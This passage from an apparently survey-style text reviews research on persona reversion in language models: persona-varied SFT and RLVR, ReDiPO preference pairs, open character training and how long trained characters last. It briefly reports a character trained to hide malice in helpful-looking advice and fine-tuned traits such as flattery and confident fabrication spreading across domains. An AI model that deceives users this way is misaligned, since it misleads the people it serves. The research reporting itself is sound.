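The paper gives no error bars for PersonaGym. Allowing for rounding, each task score multiplied by 32 is a whole number, as expected if two judges each gave one mark to each of the 16 personas. The 0.35 gain would then be a total of about 11 points across 32 marks. If marks typically vary by about a point and are independent, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.25. A gain of 0.35 could easily be chance, but a gain of 0.78 probably is not.

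The 0.78 has a different weakness. GPT-5-mini, one of the two judges, had also written the test questions and the persona-voiced solutions, so it may have favoured a model trained on its own prose.

The pattern also disappears in the scores for way of speaking. These are closer to what this reference means by voice than the persona consistency scores are, since a model could gain on persona consistency by saying it is a ship's mechanic called Brannock while still writing in polite paragraphs. On way of speaking, persona prompts add 0.10 under SFT and 0.31 under RLVR, while rewriting the solutions lowers the score by 0.16.

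The researchers also wanted to keep a model's accuracy steady whatever persona it plays. On the harder problems of MATH500, adding personas to RLVR raised accuracy under the worst persona from 34 to 41 per cent. For some characters, higher accuracy can conflict with faithful role-play. One test persona is "dumb and lazy", and a model that plays him faithfully ought to get more problems wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their theory of a style competence filter, which covers accuracy, does not predict the role-play results.

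### When a larger model writes the solutions

In a further six runs, larger models wrote the solutions and Llama 3.1 8B learned them through SFT. In three of these runs, the teacher received the persona prompt too, so its solutions should have come in many voices. This is close to the remedy that the data explanation recommends, but the consistency scores give it little support:

| Teacher | Without personas | With personas | Change |
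|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.12 | 3.06 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.72 | 3.09 | +0.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.06 | 2.97 | −0.09 |

The average gain is 0.07, and none of the six models got back to the starting model's 3.19.

One possible reason is that students learn to drop their personas from teachers that do so. The sample from Qwen3-32B's persona-trained student doesn't fit this explanation, because it keeps up a child's voice at great length. But it gets the mathematics wrong, adding 36 and 81 to get 111, and never settles on an answer. The student that learned from the same teacher without personas also answered as a kindergartener, so SFT on ordinary solutions does not always make a model worse at playing characters. When it doesn't, persona-varied solutions have little to repair. That would explain why personas helped only the student of Llama 3.1 70B, which had lost the most, but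 not why they helped with RLVR, which had caused very little loss.

All these runs started from models that already had the default persona, so they test whether persona-varied data protect or restore role-play during a short extra stage of training. They can't show whether such data would have prevented reversion if included in the original post-training. The runs also differ in training method, with three passes over the problems for SFT and one for RLVR, and no run changed the number of steps or the KL coefficient alone. RLVR's lead over SFT therefore isn't evidence about the effect of optimization pressure. PersonaGym also can't show whether a model keeps up a character over time.

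### Teaching a model to vary its advice

Kumar and colleagues tried to fix the narrow default behavior of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which almost never challenged people who asked it for advice. They compared 13 training recipes, none of which assigned a persona, so they measured how well the model matched its stance to the situation without being told which one to take.

Three recipes used SFT on human-written replies. The first trained the model on the reply alone, the second on a short plan naming the stance followed by the reply, and the third on a rationale reconstructed from the reply, followed by the reply itself. All three restored variety. By GPT-5.4-nano's labels, the effective number of stances rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for people. SFT moved the model's variety toward that of its data, as Skobelev and colleagues found with survey answers.

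The new stances were often bad versions of the human ones. In the 199 situations where a person had challenged constructively, between 57 and 68 per cent of the imitations were Doomer replies, which challenge without offering a way forward. In a blind comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each imitation model above the original only about a quarter of the time. Imitating the human reply alone also lowered the model's score by 23 points on IFEval and 18 on GSM8K, while recipes that used model-written replies changed those scores by 3 points at most. Varying the data by using other people's text may therefore cause a model to lose skills along with its default voice.

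The more successful recipes trained the model on its own wording, using the human reply only to choose the stance. For each situation, the researchers sampled three ordinary replies from Olmo and three that it generated when given the reconstructed rationale. One recipe used SFT to train Olmo on the reply whose stance was closest to the human one. Another used DPO to prefer that reply to one with a more distant stance. Some recipes then added reinforcement learning that rewarded advice quality, scored without reference to the human reply. In use, the trained models were given only the situation.

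The table shows how often the models challenged people, without contempt, when a challenge was warranted. The 16 per cent comes from a separate test of the original model.

| Before reinforcement learning | Share that challenged | Share after reinforcement learning for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 16% | 28.6% |
| SFT on replies with the closest stance | 39.5% | 51.0% |
| DPO on the same situations | 21.4% | 33.0% |

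Reinforcement learning added about 12 points whichever model it started from, and it left the effect of the earlier data intact. This is hard to reconcile with the view that more optimization always narrows a model. It fits the more careful claim that optimization amplifies whatever earns reward, because the reward here included a score for truth and accountability. The recipes used different amounts of training, so the gap between SFT and DPO is not a fair comparison of the two methods.

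In another blind study, 159 raters compared the original model with the version trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning. They ranked the trained model higher 56 per cent of the time for longer-term help and 49.5 per cent of the time for what the person would want right away. They also judged it slightly more likely to do harm, although the model judges had predicted less harm.

The original model may already have had the information it needed to choose a fitting stance. A simple classifier trained on its activations from before it replied identified 75 per cent of the situations calling for a constructive challenge, but the model gave one in only 5 per cent of them. After the successful training, the model's replies matched the situation more often, while the classifier did about as well as before. As with the recognition repair, training seems to have taught the model to act on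 something it could already detect. But across all the stances, a classifier given only the input embeddings did almost as well as the one using activations, so much of this information may lie in the wording of the request.

### Keeping DPO and changing the pairs

DPO reduced the variety of Olmo 3 Instruct's answers, but the cause could have been the method or the preference pairs. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) kept DPO and built new pairs with a procedure they call ReDiPO.

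For each prompt, they sampled 16 replies from the base model and 16 from the finished chat model. The chat model then rewrote the base model's replies in its own style while keeping their content. After filtering out unsafe and poor replies, the researchers scored each remaining reply by its distance from its nearest neighbour:

D(y) = 1 − the highest cosine similarity between y and any other reply to the prompt.

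The researchers paired only replies with close reward-model scores and marked the one with the larger D as preferred. Suppose four replies about oil changes are about equally good, but three say nearly the same thing and the fourth recommends testing the oil in a laboratory. The fourth becomes the preferred reply in its pairs. In terms of the optimization explanation, the researchers replaced most of the quality gap between the replies with a preference for rarity.

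They tested the models on NoveltyBench, which counts the distinct answers among ten replies to a prompt. For comparison, they ran ordinary DPO for the same number of steps, using the reply with the higher quality score as the preferred one.

| Model | Base | Finished chat model | After ordinary DPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
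| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 7.4 |

On Llama, the same method reduced variety with one set of pairs and increased it with another. When the researchers chose pairs at random from Olmo's filtered replies, the count was 5.8, barely above its starting value. So the gain came from the choice of preferred reply, and another round of DPO on the same pool of replies did little by itself. Instruction-following held up on Qwen and Olmo but fell on Llama, from 74 to 68 per cent on IFEval.

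This is good evidence that preference data can determine whether DPO narrows the variety of a model's answers, but Samuel and colleagues note that they did not test variety of style. The new pairs are probably still one-voice data, because the rewriting step puts the base model's ideas into the chat model's style. Asked ten times to invent a monster, the retrained Qwen produced ten different kinds of creature, where the original had repeatedly produced the ghost of a lost child. Asked ten times about engine oil, it might offer ten different maintenance plans, all in the default persona's style. An analogous experiment on reversion would pair replies of similar quality and prefer the one that stays in character.

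### Many characters, many turns

Role-play developers have built training sets with far more characters than the 25 in *PerMix-RLVR*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCharacter*, made 20,000 synthetic characters and 306,000 pairs of prompts and in-character replies, about 15 per character. *OpenCharacter* used personas to vary the answers, whereas Tülu 3 used them to vary the questions. The researchers had a model either rewrite existing replies in the character's voice or write new ones. They trained Llama 3 8B on these pairs with SFT and tested it on characters outside the training set. Their best model did better than Llama 3 8B Instruct and came close to GPT-4o.

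Persona-varied SFT can therefore improve role-play with unfamiliar characters. But the test was again PersonaGym, which scores answers separately, and good separate answers are a poor guide to how a model will answer later in a dialogue. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models instructions written for their assigned characters, the replies lost to reference answers more often as the dialogue went on. A model could score higher at the start after persona-varied training and still decline just as fast.

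Other datasets contain longer exchanges. In *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 13,971 multi-turn dialogues for 68 characters, about 205 each. *CoSER* takes scenes with 17,966 characters from 771 books and has a model play several characters in turn. Unlike single replies, examples like these can show a model how a character sounds well after the opening exchange.

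Three studies give some evidence on whether fine-tuned characters last. *EduPersona* (2025) fine-tuned three models to play ten kinds of student and ran a ten-turn English lesson. The models kept their traits after the explicit persona prompts had disappeared, and the best scored 0.92 for consistency, whereas the agent Paul often lost his identity once his description was gone. But the students' earlier turns may have helped the models stay in character, as conversation with a human apparently did for Paul. Fine-tuning may also have made "student" the models' new default, in which case they would stay in character without following any prompt. Ten turns is also short, although characters in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' practical dialogues had begun to fade by the seventh round.

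*Point of Order* (2025) simulates civic deliberations and compares early turns with late ones. One measure is how well a classifier can identify the speaker of a turn, which should get harder if the characters all slide toward the same default voice. Fine-tuning reduced the average size of the change between early and late turns from 0.128 to 0.080, and made the change smaller in 12 of 18 comparisons. Chance alone would make it smaller in at least 12 about one time in eight.

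In one dataset, models that had only a prompt drifted by −0.302 and −0.353, while fine-tuned ones drifted in the opposite direction, by +0.160 and +0.109. Fine-tuned speakers often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on. The paper's explanation is that a long simulated meeting looks increasingly like the transcripts the models trained on. If so, a model can learn to take a conversation's length as a cue to stay in character. One-voice data would instead teach it to return to the assistant persona, since all the long conversations in such data are in the assistant's voice.

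In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, models trained on persona-varied dialogues with PPO stayed closer to their personas than those trained with SFT, and their consistency remained high as conversations grew longer. Both methods used about 39,000 lines of dialogue in which models played patients with 100 different conditions, students with 27 learning styles, and chat partners with life stories. Compared with the starting model, PPO raised the share of lines that fitted the persona by 59 per cent for chat partners, 38 per cent for patients and 21 per cent for students. These gains may overstate PPO's benefit, because the researchers tested it with the same measure they had used as its reward.

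The content of the dialogues may explain why SFT did worse. Ordinary chat models wrote them, and the paper describes how such models let a depressed patient become cheerful after a few turns. SFT on those conversations would copy both the in-character early turns and the later recovery. PPO could depart from them because its reward penalized each line that no longer fitted the patient. Adding more personas to an SFT set would not remove that problem unless the example replies also stayed in character to the end.

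## Character training, which replaces one voice with another

Character training gives a model a single new voice, unlike persona-varied data, which give it many voices to use on request. Developers choose traits for the assistant itself, such as sarcasm or warmth, and train the model to show them even when nobody has asked for a character. Because the data are still one-voice but the voice is different, researchers can test where the default persona comes from. If a model falls back on the voice of its training replies, then training it on sarcastic replies should make it fall back on sarcasm. If it inherited its default from pretraining, the sarcasm from a short round of training should be superficial, and a disturbance should bring back the polite assistant.

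This test can't separate the data explanation from the optimization explanation. Under both, training that favours sarcastic replies makes the model sarcastic, and stronger optimization only makes it more so. The test can show whether training determines which persona a model reverts to, but not why the model is hard to move away from that persona.

Large developers already train their models' characters, but they publish more about the goal than the method. According to *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic wants its models to show traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Anthropic's method builds on Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques its own replies against written principles. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, a public document that lists the behaviour it wants. The companies don't disclose the full details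 of this training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the data is in the chosen voice or how strongly the training optimizes for it.

### Three steps to a new default

Maiya and colleagues published what they describe as the first open version of character training. They started from three small chat models that already had the default assistant persona (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and trained a separate copy of each model for each of 11 characters. These include a sarcastic assistant, a poetic one, a remorseful one that keeps apologising, and a misaligned one that hides malice in helpful-looking advice. All 11 are kinds of assistant, so they are closer to the old default than a character who isn't an assistant, such as a ship's mechanic, would be.

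For each character, the researchers first wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. One in the humorous character's constitution begins, "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".

The next step, distillation, used DPO. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The model being trained answered the same prompts as it normally would. In every pair, the teacher's reply was marked as preferred and the ordinary reply as rejected. The researchers left the constitution out of the training examples, so the model learned to answer in character without being told to.

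DPO has no natural stopping point on data like these. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the natural logarithm of the odds of the in-character reply over the ordinary one, and let k be the KL coefficient, which was 0.1 here. The DPO loss on a pair is

ln[1 + exp(−km)].

The loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.31 when m reaches 10, by which point the odds of the new voice over the old one have grown about 22,000-fold. It would keep falling with further training because every training pair favors the new voice. How far the model moves therefore depends on how long training runs and on an extra penalty the researchers added for departing from the starting model.

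In the last step, introspection, the distilled model wrote its own training data, again with the constitution in its system prompt. It responded 1,000 times to each of ten requests, which included writing a Wikipedia-style biography of itself and a letter to an earlier version of itself. The nonchalant Llama said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained the model on all 12,000 texts with SFT, again without the constitution.

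Distillation used about 6 million tokens and introspection about 8 million. If that is enough to replace a default persona, a developer doesn't need to outweigh all the assistant data the model was trained on earlier.

### Telling the model to stop

A character that is only role-play should disappear when a user asks the model to drop it. Maiya and colleagues tested this by adding each of eight instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only," to 500 prompts. A classifier guessed from each reply which of the 11 characters the model was supposed to have. They scored its guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of a character's replies and is usually right when it names that character.

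They also gave the original models the same characters, either by putting the constitution in a system prompt or by steering the model's activations toward the character. The prompted models were the most brittle and often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Steering was much more robust on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The character-trained models had the highest average scores, and the full method did better than distillation alone.

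When told to be natural, the prompted and the trained models may both have gone back to their defaults, which were the generic assistant for the prompted models and the new character for the trained ones. If so, the result supports the prediction that training determines which persona a model reverts to.

However, only about half of the eight instructions tell the model to be itself, for instance to respond "in the way you would normally", and a sarcastic model follows these by staying sarcastic. The others ask for a neutral tone, or for the style of "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", so a model that stays sarcastic is ignoring the user. A model with a firm new default that also followed instructions would score high on the first group and low on the second. Because Maiya and colleagues average over all eight, a model that is less steerable scores higher, as if its character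 were deeper.

The classifier also had to assign every reply to one of the 11 characters, with no category for the generic assistant. A low score therefore shows that the intended traits faded, but not what replaced them. The claim that the generic assistant replaced them is based on the researchers' description of the replies.

### When the old assistant speaks first

In a second test, the conversation itself pulled the model toward its old voice. The original model answered the user's first message as the ordinary assistant. The user then wrote, "Tell me more," and a trained model wrote the next reply. The classifier scored only this second reply, averaged over the 11 characters:

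| F1 score of the second reply | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| After distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After distillation alone, the models mostly stayed in character, but they reverted to the old assistant persona more often than fully trained models did. The old persona was therefore still available, and a single reply in its voice sometimes brought it back. After introspection, the models' shortfall from a perfect score was 59 to 76 per cent smaller.

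This test is closer to reversion than the first, because nobody asked the model to change its manner. But it covers only one follow-up after one reply. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' long dialogues, characters took several rounds to fade even when users made practical requests.

### More data or more training?

The gain from introspection can't show which cause matters, because that step more than doubled the number of training tokens, switched from DPO to SFT, and replaced the teacher's writing with the model's own.

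The new data may have helped because it contained longer conversations. Each distillation example was a single prompt with a single reply, so none showed the character replying a second time, whereas the self-conversations showed it speaking over ten turns. A model that learned the character only for opening replies could easily lose it at "Tell me more". Under the optimization explanation, the format of the data doesn't matter, because any additional training toward the same character would move the model further toward it. Using the extra 8 million tokens for more distillation pairs would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

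A later study suggests that the amount of training alone can matter a lot. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained two Gemma and two Qwen models to be moderately cautious with money and other resources. For example, the character prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100, but prefers a 75 per cent chance of $600 to a certain $5. Each model wrote replies to open-ended prompts, and training moved its word probabilities toward those of a frozen copy that had the constitution in its system prompt. The researchers measured which gambles the models chose, not how they sounded.

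All four models followed the constitution well when it was in the prompt. During training, the Gemma models changed little until about 2 million tokens, then improved sharply and eventually almost matched the prompted copies. The Qwen models improved early but levelled off well below the prompted copies. Dhoot and colleagues conclude that the amount of training and the choice of model mattered more than most details of the constitution.

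Wording had some effect. On all four models, statements of identity such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than rules for particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

More training steps mean more optimization pressure, so the Gemma result fits the optimization explanation. But the loss in this training is lowest when the model behaves like the prompted copy, so unlike DPO on one-sided pairs, it doesn't reward exaggerating the character. Gemma may have needed the extra steps just to learn the character, which would also fit the data explanation.

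### Moved, not loosened

Maiya and colleagues found that models had stronger preferences among traits after character training. Those preferences would have weakened if the models had merely lost the old persona. The researchers gave a model two words from a list of about 150 traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. A judge model then identified the chosen trait from the reply to an ordinary user message. From 25,000 such replies, the researchers calculated an Elo score for each trait, like the ratings used for chess players.

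The three models, each from a different developer, started with different default styles. Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more often colloquial, and Gemma more excitable. Training all three on the constitution for a loving character made their trait rankings much more similar, raising the average rank correlation between them from 0.44 to 0.87.

The scores also spread out, so the models favoured some traits and avoided others more strongly than before. The constitutions list only the traits the researchers wanted, but training suppressed their opposites too, such as arrogance in the loving models. This could matter to a user who assigns a persona, because a model that has learned to avoid arrogance may also avoid the impatience that makes Brannock convincing.

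The new traits can also spread to subjects the training didn't cover. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned on a character's replies in one domain showed its traits in others, including career advice and car maintenance. Flattery and confident fabrication carried over more strongly than malice. The optimization explanation depends on this kind of spread, since a preference learned on ordinary prompts would have to affect persona prompts too.

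### Asking a trained character to play somebody else

These tests show that character training changes the default persona, but Maiya and colleagues didn't test whether their models could hold a different persona that a user assigned. Suppose a user tells the sarcastic Llama to be Brannock and asks about filters for fifteen turns. If it becomes sarcastic about oil changes, training has changed the persona it reverts to, even from an assigned role. If it offers five polite bullet points, it still reverts to the older assistant persona. It might also stay Brannock, perhaps because sarcasm is close to gruffness.

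There is some reason to expect character training to make a model hard to steer. Its KL coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to an inverse temperature of 10. The DPO runs of Dierking and colleagues, which also used one-sided pairs, left models easy to steer at an inverse temperature of 0.5 but hard to steer at 20. Those runs concerned values and used a different model, so we can't predict from them how a Llama model trained to be sarcastic would behave.

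*Story Imprinting* gives a reason for optimism. It trained a model on stories in which helpful characters had one arbitrary habit and a rival type of character had another. When the rivals were dismissive, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 per cent. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive moved it toward the dismissive characters' habit. The model had kept the two types of character distinct, and a prompt could still bring out the one that was not its default. But the stories contained both types, whereas in *Open Character Training* the only other voice was the one that DPO taught the model to reject.

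Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied the open method to characters much less like an assistant: ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. The system prompt still described the character during testing, so the results concern how well training supports an assigned persona, not what the model does by default.

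In one test, a judge rated open-ended answers from 0 (generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character). Llama 3.3 70B averaged 59 with the system prompt alone and 87 after SFT on 300 in-character answers. So the prompted model's answers fell well short of the character even without a long conversation, and a small amount of training data in the character's voice closed most of the gap.

Another test covered the characters' beliefs. The researchers had the model assert something false that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, then told it that many experts disagreed. After SFT, Llama stood by the claim 14 per cent of the time and Qwen 3 8B 17 per cent. After the open character-training method, Llama did so 62 per cent of the time and Qwen 42 per cent. Again, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the amount of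 training, since character training included both DPO and introspection.

Sturgeon and colleagues add that models often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character. A persona can therefore lose its opinions but keep its manner. Brannock might still talk gruffly about bearings while agreeing with whatever the user said about them, and a test of voice alone would not detect the change.

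*OSPD* (2026) trains models to follow characters described in a prompt and tests them over long conversations. After SFT, persona consistency fell by 22.0 points between 10 and 60 turns. It fell by only 5.2 points after the model had also learned from its own long conversations. A test of this length on models with a trained default voice could show which voice they use when they fail to keep the assigned one.

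### Putting the character in before post-training

All of this work gives a new character to a model that already has one. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder and colleagues introduced the character from the start, so there was no earlier assistant to displace. They added reflections on the training documents, which averaged 53 tokens each and made up about 0.55 per cent of the training mix. A special marker preceded each reflection, which let the model learn that the commentator and the document's author were different speakers.

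The researchers tested whether the assistant could draw on this character for things it had never seen in SFT. For each of five articles of the written constitution, they removed every SFT example that cited it and trained the model on the rest. A model without the reflections never cited the missing article, but one that had seen them throughout pretraining still cited it 21 per cent as often as when SFT had included those examples. Part of the assistant's character must therefore have come from pretraining.

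The researchers also compared two ways of achieving persona binding, the link between the assistant and this character. Writing the SFT replies in the intended character produced the drop in risky choices on moral dilemmas outside the training data, while reusing the pretraining marker at the start of the assistant's turns made little difference. If the marker alone had been enough, a developer could have kept ordinary assistant replies and still got the new character.

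These tests measured values and choices. Minder and colleagues also sent the finished models harmful requests, some framed as role-play, but scored whether the models complied, not how well they played the part.

Using the reflections throughout pretraining, rather than adding them only near the end, seems to help more at larger scale. The advantage on those dilemmas was about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and about 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. Both models are small by current standards.

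### How long a trained character lasts

Later training may undo a character and move the default again before a model reaches its users. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. The models then followed their constitution less well, although those that had seen the reflections from the start still followed it better than the others. Mixing in only 3,000 safety examples in the old character, taken from the original post-training, restored most of what was lost.

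Minder and colleagues leave open whether the link between the assistant and its pretrained character survives reinforcement learning. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether a character they had added after pretraining would survive. They gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution that included two preferences the model had not shown before, one for six named cheeses and one for American companies over foreign ones. They trained the model with synthetic documents and SFT, and then with reinforcement learning in which a judge rewarded following the constitution. By the end, the model almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

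The researchers then ran further reinforcement learning with other goals. The preference for the cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for American companies often eroded, even when they kept rewarding adherence to the constitution. It also eroded when the new reward didn't conflict with the constitution.

Both preferences were trained in the same stages in the same model and then went through the same later training, so neither the method nor the overall amount of optimization explains why only one faded. The examples for each may have differed in ways that mattered, or the later tasks may have affected one more than the other. This evidence concerns preferences rather than voices, and it comes from only one character-training run for each version of the constitution.

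Other findings are just as mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite Anthropic work in which the effects of training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, and OpenAI work in which some effects of similar early training were lost. They suggest that character training may last where the later rewards don't favour the opposite behaviour, though the fading preference for American companies shows that this isn't always enough.
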